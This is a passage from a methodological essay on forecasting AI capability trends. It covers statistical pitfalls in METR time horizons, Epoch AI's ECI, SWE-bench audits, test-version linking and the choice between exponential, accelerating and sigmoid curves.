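where $\sigma_i$ is the standard error of model $i$'s result and $\sigma_m$ is the real scatter of models around the trend. Leaving out $\sigma_m$ would give too much influence to any model with a very precise result, since even a perfectly measured model can be above or below the trend. METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a standard error of 0.89 doublings, compared with 0.51 for a typical interval of a factor of two each way. If $\sigma_m$ is 0.3, Claude Opus 4.5 counts about 40% as much as a typical model.

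Weights don't account for errors that several models share. For those, the forecaster can resample the tasks and the models together:

1. Draw a set of task families, with the tasks and attempts inside them, and recalculate every model's horizon from that same set.
2. Draw a set of models at random with replacement, and fit the trend to their recalculated horizons.
3. Record the slope and the forecast, then repeat the procedure several thousand times.

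Each round should use the same tasks for every model. If the forecaster drew separate tasks for each model, a favorable set would raise one model's horizon but not the others', and shared error would look like independent scatter. For a prediction interval, each round also needs a random deviation for the future model.

The forecaster can also vary the human task times in each round, using Barry's estimates of their noise. This makes the interval wider, as it should. But it doesn't correct the bias at the upper end, because it adds noise to times that are already noisy. The bias needs a separate correction, such as SIMEX, or at least a second forecast with the recent horizons reduced by 30%.

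A result beyond the test's range should be treated as a lower bound. If a model's horizon is "at least 16 hours", the fit should penalise a line that passes well below 16 hours at that date, but not one that passes above it. The likelihood, which measures how well a line explains the data, depends on the distance between the result and the line for an ordinary result. For a lower bound, it is instead the probability that a model following the line would exceed the bound.

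Treating a lower bound as an exact measurement can reverse a conclusion. Suppose one trend line predicts a horizon of 14 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and another predicts 30 hours, both with a scatter of 0.34 doublings. If the forecaster enters the result as exactly 16 hours, it favours the first line by 30 to 1. If the forecaster enters it as a lower bound of 16 hours, it favours the second by 3.5 to 1. That second ratio still overstates the evidence, because METR's interval extends down to 8.5 hours. Including this measurement error reduces the ratio to about 2 to 1.

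Leaving out models whose horizons are known only as lower bounds would be worse than including them as bounds, because they would be excluded for doing well, and the remaining models would make progress look too slow. But if the next three models also had horizons of "at least 16 hours", their results would be compatible with rapid growth or none at all.

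## Which models and which versions of the test the history covers

Leaving out models that scored too high for the test to measure accurately makes progress look slower than it is. Other choices about which models to include, and revisions to the test, can distort a trend just as much.

### What each choice of models describes

A line fitted to every release describes the typical model, and it can flatten if developers start releasing many small, cheap models alongside their best ones. Most forecasts about risk need the best model available at each date, which means fitting the line only to record-setters. A forecaster can also fit a line to only one developer's models, or only to open-weight ones.

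METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses only record-setting models for its trendlines. Of the 33 models METR had tested on its original suite, 17 were the best at the time. For the expanded suite of January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 models, partly because those far behind the frontier were unlikely to change the trend. That is reasonable for a trend in records, but the newer results can't show how quickly typical models improve.

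Open-weight models usually trail the frontier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which suggests a lag of roughly four months. If the lag stays constant, the open-weight trend has the same slope as the frontier trend. With a doubling time of 131 days, a four-month lag puts the open-weight trend at about half the frontier's level.

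A change in the mix of models can change the slope of a trend even if each group of models keeps improving at a constant rate. Suppose the best models improve by 2 doublings a year, and an evaluator tests one every three months for three years. In the last year, the evaluator also tests four open-weight models, each one doubling behind the best model at the time. A line fitted to all 16 results rises by 1.76 doublings a year, so the doubling time appears to be 6.8 months instead of 6.

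The history also omits some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, which METR lists as having no time horizon. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR gives priority to those that inform assessments of autonomy-related risk. Open-weight models need a hosting provider that runs them correctly and, because many of METR's tasks are private, retains no data. A forecaster can check how much a missing model matters by refitting the trend with a high and a low guess for its result.

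### Record-setters and early outliers

A trend fitted only to record-setting models is sensitive to early errors because each record determines which later models are included. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 models, one every three months, and their true horizons double twice a year. The evaluator measures every model correctly except the first, whose horizon it overestimates by a factor of four. None of the next four models beats that inflated result, so the record-only history excludes all four.

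| Fit | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Forecast one year after the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trend | 2.00 | 6.0 months | correct |
| All 12 models | 1.69 | 7.1 months | 32% too low |
| The 8 record-setters | 1.33 | 9.0 months | 53% too low |

The error distorts both fits, but it distorts the record-only fit more because it also excludes from that fit the four models that would have corrected it. An error of the same size in the last model would affect both fits equally because it would exclude no models.

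Resampling the models can reveal the problem if the forecaster picks out the record-setters again in each draw. The first model, which is the outlier, is missing from about 35% of the draws. Those draws give a slope of 2, while most of the others give slopes near 1.3. This wide split shows that the result depends on one model, but not which slope is right. If the forecaster picked out the record-setters only once, before resampling, the models displaced by the outlier would stay excluded even in draws without it.

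The forecaster can also vary each result within its measurement error and choose the record-setters again. In METR's January 2026 results, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes and Claude Opus 4, released a month later, had 101. If both estimates had independent errors of the usual size, a factor of two either way, there would be about a 36% chance that Claude Opus 4 actually had the longer horizon. The two models took largely the same tasks, so the ranking is probably more reliable than that.

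Records also tend to overstate capability, because a model is more likely to set one when its measurement error is positive. This bias grows with the number of models tested. Suppose all the leading models in a given year are equally capable and their measured horizons have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The best of two results will be 0.28 doublings too high on average, and the best of ten 0.77 too high. An evaluator who goes from testing two such models a year to ten therefore adds about half a doubling of apparent progress.

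### A trend fitted only to GPT models

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, projected AI capabilities to 2030 from METR's 80% time horizons. Their data file had 32 models, but they fitted the line only to the ten whose names contained "gpt".

This is an odd sample even for describing OpenAI's progress. It leaves out the company's o1 and o3 reasoning models but includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that wasn't meant to be its strongest. Five of the ten models are versions of GPT-4, counting GPT-4o, so they add less information than five unrelated models would. The sample has no models released between May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, and August 2025, so the fit has no data from the period when reasoning models arrived and the pace may have changed.

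The narrow sample made little difference to the rate here. The ten models gave a doubling time of about seven months, and O'Neill and colleagues fitted all 32 and got 6.8 months, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 7.8. Both samples run from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the models at the two ends largely determine the slope. The choice of sample would matter much more for a trend since 2024, because only GPT-4o, any 2024 versions of GPT-4 and three others of the ten GPT models would remain.

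O'Neill and colleagues also compared METR's trend with other measures of AI progress, which they selected partly by how well a trend fitted. They required at least five observations, an $R^2$ of at least 0.50 and a fairly narrow confidence interval for the doubling time. Of 298 series, 158 passed, and they presented 12 of them. This is a sensible way to find examples of exponential growth, but the 12 can't show how common steady growth is, because the selection removed the series without it.

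### The ECI's coverage rules

Epoch AI fits the ECI to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It drops models with fewer than four benchmark scores because their estimates would be too uncertain. It also excludes models released before 2023 because it has too little data on them, though it hopes to extend its coverage.

The history excludes models from before 2023, which limits what it can show about changes of pace. The apparent size of the 2024 acceleration depended heavily on three of the excluded models, and the remaining data covers little more than a year before the acceleration. The estimate of the current pace is much less affected because it depends on later models.

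The four-score rule exists because a joint scale relies on models with scores on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks together. A model with only one score provides no link, because some capability value will always reproduce that score exactly. A second score gives one comparison between two benchmarks, and four scores give three. If two groups of benchmarks had no models in common, one group's whole scale could shift up or down without making the fit worse.

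A new benchmark adds two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope. Estimating both requires at least two models whose capabilities are already known and clearly different, and a third to check the estimates. The models' scores must also be well away from 0% and 100%, where large differences in capability barely change the score. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

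Their original fit had about five scores for each of its 253 parameters. When they lowered the minimum number of scores, most capability estimates changed little, but more models had implausibly high or low ones. They also refitted the scale 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend doesn't depend on any particular benchmark, but the choice of benchmarks can change the rate by about a fifth.

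Epoch AI also uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. This is meant to capture the model's best performance, but it favours models tested in more settings. If four settings are equally good and their scores have random errors of 3 percentage points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so agreement between the ECI and METR's trend is not fully independent evidence, although a single benchmark should have limited influence on the index.

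### Missing data on computing power

Some forecasts relate capability to the computing power used in training instead of to the release date, so they need both numbers for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and found both numbers for only seven.

| | Compute estimate | No compute estimate |
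|---|---|---|
| Closed, with a METR horizon | 7 | 19 |
| Closed, without a METR horizon | 1 | 0 |
| Open-weight, without a METR horizon | 35 | 0 |

Many systems have a compute estimate and many have a METR horizon, but the two groups mostly don't overlap. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon in Costa's data. No closed system from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate.

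Whether a compute estimate exists for a system depends on the developer, the release date and whether the model is open, so the seven systems with complete data are a small and biased sample. A line fitted to them describes a few older closed models, and a forecaster would need further evidence to apply it to the closed models of 2026. Costa notes that a trend over release dates can still be useful when compute data are missing.

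Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative events in the data, which were mostly benchmark results, and found that 52 (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. METR's results share tasks, methods and possibly errors, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend. Without a comparable long-running programme elsewhere, nobody can estimate how much of the trend is specific to METR.

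The 73% figure probably overstates how much METR dominates the data. The data include both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52 METR events. If each system counted once, METR's share would be 26 of 45, or 58%.

The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa selected the systems partly for the analysis he had planned, so the percentages describe his sample, not AI research as a whole. For example, the lack of open-weight horizons is partly due to his use of Time Horizon 1.1. METR had earlier published horizons for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. A forecaster could add them to the seven, but that would combine results from two versions of METR's suite.

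### Joining two versions of a test

When researchers revise a test, they can connect the old results to the new ones through models that have taken both versions. For METR's horizons, the simplest link is a straight line on the logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = c + g\,\log_2 h_{\text{old}} + e$$

If $g$ is 1, the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which changes the level of the trend but not the doubling time. If $g$ is greater than 1, the new version spreads the models further apart, so the same progress looks faster. The doubling time on the new version is the old one divided by $g$.

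METR published horizons on both versions for seven models.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

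Costa estimated $g$ at 1.206 from seven systems, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. Dividing it by 1.206 gives 137 days, and the interval for $g$ gives a range from 119 to 162 days. Over a year, a doubling time of 119 days means growth of 8.4 times, compared with 4.8 times for 162 days. This difference comes only from uncertainty about how the two versions relate.

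A least-squares fit to the seven pairs in the table gives a slightly higher $g$ of 1.26. Costa accessed METR's data in August 2026, after METR corrected the fitting mistake described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction narrowed the gap between weak and strong models, which would reduce $g$, so it probably accounts for much of the difference.

With $g$ at 1.26, a 5-minute horizon on the old suite corresponds to 2.6 minutes on the new one, one hour stays about the same, and four hours becomes nearly six. The table doesn't provide much support for such a smooth conversion, because it has two models with horizons below 10 minutes, five at about an hour or more, and none in between. The five newer models alone give a $g$ of 1.03, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5, so the evidence that the new suite stretches the scale comes almost entirely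 from two versions of GPT-4.

Costa left out each system in turn and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. This is limited evidence that the slope is stable, because when one version of GPT-4 is left out, the other still largely determines the lower end of the line. Leaving out both would be a better test, since they are closely related models.

The link is even less reliable outside the range of the seven models. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its full trend since 2019 combines their old horizons with new ones for later models. Applying the conversion to GPT-2 would reduce its horizon from 2 seconds to about 0.3 seconds. That would be hard to justify because all 73 tasks METR added came from HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, whereas the tasks that take people only seconds belong to a separate set. METR's choice to leave GPT-2's value unchanged seems reasonable, although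 only retesting could confirm it.

### How many common models a link needs

A comparison of seven models can reliably detect only a large change of scale. Costa calculated that a departure from $g = 1$ would have to be at least 0.25 for a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time. The test would detect a departure of 0.206, the size he observed, only about 63% of the time.

The standard error of $g$ is 0.072 for these seven models. For the test to have 80% power, the departure must be about 3.5 standard errors, which is large enough for the estimate to exceed the test's threshold even if sampling error lowers it somewhat. With more models, the required multiple falls to about 2.9 and the standard error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so detecting a 10% departure takes 31 models.

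Costa did the same for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Six systems had scores on both tests, but detecting a 10% departure would require 23 systems.

These figures assume that additional models would scatter around the link as much as the existing ones and cover a similar range of old scores. If the models in the METR comparison covered a 50% wider range, about 15 would be enough instead of 31. Evaluators who revise a test should therefore retest weak, middling and strong models, not only the latest releases.

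The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, but errors in them make the estimated link too shallow. With errors of the usual size, $g$ would be about 6% too low if the errors on the two versions were unrelated. The errors are probably related, because METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, 102 of them unchanged.

Some forecasts need less precision than this. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 10% error in $g$ changes a one-year forecast by a factor of 1.2 and a three-year forecast by a factor of 1.8. A user who can tolerate a factor-of-two error could ignore the error in $g$ at one year, but at three years it would use up most of the tolerance.

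METR had old horizons for 33 models and could in principle have retested 31 of them, but some were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew them. Open-weight models are useful for linking versions of the test because anyone who has a copy can test them again years later.

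For tests scored as percentages, the result can also depend on the scale. With MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa got a slope of 1.31 from the raw percentages, 1.98 from their logarithms and 0.98 from their logits, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The new test seems to spread models further apart when scores are compared as raw percentages, but the spread seems almost unchanged when they are compared as logits. Logits suit scores with a fixed maximum better, because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Even so, MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more reasoning, so a good statistical link wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

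### Changes in software and computing budgets

Results can also change when the tasks stay the same but the scaffold changes. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools and manages its successive steps, and most agent tests use one. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that METR originally used one scaffold for most models and adapted it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. METR now tries each new model on a small set of tasks and picks a suitable scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex. This brings out more of each model's ability, but the trend then includes progress in scaffolds as well as models.

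In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and also switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. With Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, both higher with Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either system. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates.

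Without such paired tests, a forecaster can allow for a change by adding a step to the trend:

$$y = a + bx + dz + e$$

Here $z$ is 0 for results from before the change and 1 for later ones, and $d$ is the size of the step. Including the step can make the estimate of $b$ much less precise, because the fit has to separate the step from ordinary progress. If the results are evenly spaced and the change comes halfway through, the standard error of $b$ doubles, and offsetting that would take about four times as many results. Testing a few models under both conditions gives a direct estimate of $d$ and avoids most of this loss of precision.

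Costa points out that a fixed budget for running each model can understate a model's ability or change the ranking of models. If evaluators instead give each generation a larger budget, the trend partly measures the increase in budget. Either policy can support a forecast, provided the forecaster assumes it will continue.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified shows how faults in a test can distort a history of scores in two directions at once. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow rise.

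OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems, such as tests that required a function name not given in the problem. Those 82 were 59.4% of the audited problems and 16% of the full set. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, so the apparent slowdown occurred just below a limit created by faults in the test.

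Contamination, where models have seen test material during training, raises scores instead. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the project's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score.

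The audit doesn't show how much contamination raised scores overall, so a forecaster can't use it to correct the old history. It also doesn't show that the problem is equally serious elsewhere. Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that developers report with those on benchmarks they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

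Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark as flawed. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems. It made major improvements to its scaffold in February 2026, so a jump in its results around then might not come from better models.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months. OpenAI has since carried out a similar audit of that benchmark. If a forecaster placed these scores after those from SWE-bench Verified, ability would appear to collapse and then recover rapidly. To join the two histories, the forecaster would need models with scores on both benchmarks and would first have to remove the faulty and contaminated problems.

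## When the data cannot tell one curve from another

Even accurate results from one unchanged test can fit several curves, and the forecast then depends on which one the forecaster picks.

### Four curves with nearly the same past

Forecasters mostly choose among four shapes. In the formulas below, $h$ is the time horizon and $d$ the release date. The parameter counts leave out the size of the scatter.

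| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $h = a + bd$ | 2 |
| Exponential | $\log_2 h = a + bd$ | 2 |
| Accelerating | $\log_2 h = a + bd + cd^2$, with $c > 0$ | 3 |
| Sigmoid | $h = \dfrac{L}{1+e^{-k(d-d_0)}}$ | 3 |

The sigmoid levels off at a ceiling, $L$. It reaches half of that ceiling at its midpoint, $d_0$, which is also its inflection point, where the gains in minutes stop growing and start to shrink. A rearrangement shows why early data reveal so little about the ceiling:

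$$h = L\,e^{k(d-d_0)}\left(1-\frac{h}{L}\right)$$

The first part is an ordinary exponential, and the bracket is the fraction of it that remains. At 10% of its ceiling, the sigmoid is only 10%, or 0.15 doublings, below the exponential. The gap grows to 0.42 doublings at 25% and a full doubling at the midpoint. The six time horizons in the worked example scattered by 0.34 doublings, so the scatter in one model's result could easily hide the bend until the sigmoid is well past 10% of its ceiling.

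Well before the midpoint, the bracket is close to 1, so the ceiling and the midpoint affect the curve only through the product $L\,e^{-kd_0}$. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that product unchanged. Early data therefore can't distinguish a low ceiling with an early midpoint from a high ceiling with a later one.

Suppose the horizon has doubled every six months for two years and now stands at 5 hours. The table extends this trend with an exponential, an accelerating curve whose growth rate rises each year by half a doubling per year, and two sigmoids.

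| Time after the last model | Exponential | Accelerating | Sigmoid, 50-hour ceiling | Sigmoid, 500-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 h | 14 h | 9 h | 10 h |
| 1 year | 20 h | 38 h | 15 h | 19 h |
| 2 years | 80 h | 360 h | 32 h | 70 h |
| 3 years | 320 h | 4,800 h | 44 h | 196 h |

During the two years of data, the other three curves stay within 0.17 doublings of the exponential, which is half the usual scatter, but three years later the highest forecast is about 110 times the lowest.

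These data do rule out the straight line. A line in hours through the first and last values would put the horizon a year ago at 2 hours 40 minutes, more than double the actual 1 hour 15 minutes.

A longer history would help a lot with the accelerating curve. For $n$ evenly spaced models over $T$ years, with scatter $s$, the standard error of $c$ is roughly

$$\text{SE}(c) \approx \frac{13.4\,s}{T^2\sqrt{n}}$$

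In the example, $c$ is 0.25. With 12 models over two years and a scatter of 0.34 doublings, the standard error of its estimate is 0.33, which is too large to detect the acceleration reliably. Two more years of data at the same release rate would cut the standard error to 0.06. For an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration within the original two years, the forecaster would need about 160 models.

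### Scores between 0 and 100%

Most benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so forecasters know the ceiling unless faulty problems lower it, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. But the flat ends of the curve contain little information about the rate of progress. If the score $p$ is a sigmoid function of capability, a small gain in capability raises $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero at both ends.

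On a 200-problem test, a gain in capability that raises the score from 50% to 60% moves it by 2.8 standard errors. The same gain would raise a score of 95% to only 96.6%, about one standard error, and a score of 99% to 99.3%, half a standard error. Measuring capability as precisely as at 50% would take about five times as many problems at 95% and 25 times as many at 99%.

Low scores have the same weakness. Suppose the best score in three successive years is 2%, 5% and 12%. On the logit scale, these are equal steps of 0.95, and continuing them gives 26%, 48% and 70%. An exponential fits the three scores about as well, but continuing it gives 29%, 72% and then an impossible 176%. The step sizes are also uncertain, because 2% of 200 problems is four solved problems, and luck could easily have made it two or six. The first step on the logit scale would be about three times as large with two solved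 as with six.

A sigmoid forecast can be badly wrong even when every result comes from the same model. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this with saved checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They fitted a sigmoid to the model's accuracy against the logarithm of training steps, using results up to 80,000 steps, then extended the curve about 18-fold, to 1.4 million steps.

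On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the sigmoid fitted the early checkpoints well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9, but missed the final accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. On OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice test, the same method predicted the final accuracy almost exactly. The average miss across ten tests was 5.5 points, and nothing in the early fit on HellaSwag showed that its forecast would be one of the poor ones.

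Patel and colleagues did better with a different predictor, based on how closely the model's word-by-word predictions followed worked solutions. It missed by 2.4 points on average. They chose it from 80 candidates by fitting each to the first half of the early checkpoints and testing it on the rest. This result comes from one training run and may not carry over to a trend across different developers' models. But forecasters can use the same selection method, judging a curve by how well it predicts later results left out of the fit.

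### Moss's four trajectories

METR's time horizons show the same ambiguity in real data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's task results in a single statistical model instead of first estimating each horizon and then drawing a line through them. The probability that AI model $m$ completes task $i$ is

$$p_{mi} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

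where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ the task's difficulty and $a_i$ how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task. That random amount turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

Moss tried four curves for how ability changes with release date, allowing each AI model to deviate from the curve. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. The table gives the mean date in brackets and a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the date with 95% probability if the assumed statistical model is right.

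| Curve for ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 (Sep 2028) | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 (Jul 2032) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 (Nov 2027) | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 (Dec 2029) |
| Power law | 3 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 (Jan 2028) | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 (Jun 2030) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Moss connects the odd-looking 125-year threshold with the AI Futures group's forecasts of when AI will automate coding. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 more doublings, which would take nearly four years on the linear curve and about two on the quadratic. The curves' modest disagreement about the one-month date therefore becomes a large one about the 125-year date.

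The four curves fitted almost equally well. Moss compared them with a leave-one-out score, which fits each curve to all the results but one, takes the log-probability it gives the omitted result, and adds these up over all the results. The totals differed by at most about 6 points. Moss also reports a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes) of 0.067 for all four.

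A leave-one-out score normally removes one result at a time, so the AI model's other results still show how able it is, whichever curve is used. Removing all the results of the latest AI models and predicting them would be a much harder test of the curves. Near-equal leave-one-out scores therefore show that this test can't separate the curves, but another test of METR's data might.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitting it to the data didn't move the estimated date from where Moss's prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, had put it. Priors also influence the other forecasts. AI coding assistants chose the priors, and Moss didn't check how much the results depended on them. The credible intervals are too narrow because Moss treated the human task times as exact.

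A METR researcher replied that METR has data back to 2019 and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit it, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four curves to the old and new results together. The scores moved even closer, to within about 3 points, so the older data did not distinguish the curves in the way the researcher expected.

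In the refit, models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet created a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. Moss considered adding a curve with two slopes but didn't run it because the fits were slow. Without such a curve, a forecaster can mistake a single change of pace for continuing acceleration.

Suppose the pace rose once, from 2 to 3 doublings a year, halfway through a four-year history. An accelerating curve can stay within 0.19 doublings of the true path throughout those four years. But the pace keeps rising on that curve, so its forecast is 1.7 times too high after one year and 3.8 times too high after two. A test for a break would have to rule out either the single rise or the accelerating curve, which is hard with so few models.

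### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a three-parameter sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the inflection point had already passed.

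The fit minimises squared errors in minutes, so the newest models count far more than the old ones. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 30, but this adds less than one squared minute to the total. A 1% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds about three squared minutes. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, where the factor-of-30 error would count about 100,000 times as much as the 1% error.

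The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, a typical miss of about 5 minutes. For METR's exponential it was 340, a typical miss of about 18 minutes. These figures can't show that the sigmoid is the better curve, because only the sigmoid was fitted to minimize error in minutes. It also has an extra parameter, and both errors were measured on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. A fair comparison would fit both curves using the same measure of error and then test them on later models.

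Growth in the best time horizon, measured in minutes, showed some sign of slowing. On METR's old task suite, the best horizon grew by 0.75 minutes a day between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, by 0.39 between o3 and GPT-5, and by 0.34 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the apparent slowdown depended on very imprecise results.

The finding also depended on where the data ended. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 1.4 minutes a day, faster than in any earlier period. METR published the 289-minute measurement in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date.

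The midpoint also gives an estimate of the ceiling. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have passed through roughly 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at about twice that, or 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was already 45% above the ceiling, but its interval started at 110 minutes and so didn't exclude it.

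Later results exceeded the 200-minute ceiling, even after converting it to METR's newer suite. A straight-line conversion between the two suites raises the ceiling to about 275 minutes. Applying GPT-5's 55% increase, the largest for any retested model, would instead raise it from 200 to 310. METR estimates 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lowest of Barry's alternative estimates for that model is 320. For Claude Mythos Preview, the lower end of METR's interval is 510 minutes.

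Ge and colleagues didn't offer the sigmoid as a forecast. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their main argument uses a second model, in which reasoning is a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids for the language model and for reasoning, and $r$ applies only to models that reason. When one technology slows, the other can keep the product growing. Growth from a series of such technologies can look exponential for years, until new ones stop arriving. What produced past growth therefore matters, because the same trend could come from one steady process or from several breakthroughs that happened to come close together.

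The fit put the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026, more than six months after the last model in the data. The rearranged formula shows why this made the ceiling on reasoning hard to estimate. Ge and colleagues say that their model assumes the plateau, and its timing depends on whether there is another breakthrough. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so we can't use earlier results to distinguish the two. By then the best models had reached the limit of METR's suite.

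The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as a position paper with a stronger title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still says that the inflection point has passed and that the aim isn't a rigorous forecast, and it now also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The evidence supports the warning about fragile forecasts much better than it supports the new title.

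### The shape depends on the scale

Whether progress is exponential also depends on the units. Capability in the ECI's formula plays the same role as the logarithm of the time horizon in METR's formula, so a steady rise in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

A simple count of completed tasks can make progress look steady too. METR's tasks take people from about one second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks a model completes. If the horizon doubled at regular intervals, that share would rise in a straight line while the horizon in minutes curved sharply upwards.

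Taking minutes as the true scale of ability leads to the strange conclusion that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. After METR's March 2026 correction, their horizons are 293 and 719 minutes. On the logarithmic scale, that step is only about 1.3 of the 14 doublings since GPT-2. But equal steps on the logarithmic scale or the ECI are not guaranteed to be equal steps in ability either. The ECI, for instance, assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape, and a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

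A change in the measuring scale partway through a history can look like a change in the rate of progress. METR's shortest tasks come from a different set from most of its longer ones, and the newest models in the ECI were tested on newer benchmarks than the oldest. If the newer or longer tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, and the fitted curves don't fully allow for this, steady progress would appear to speed up when models reach those tests. This could account for part of the acceleration that both measures show in 2024. If both measures have this flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence that progress really sped up.

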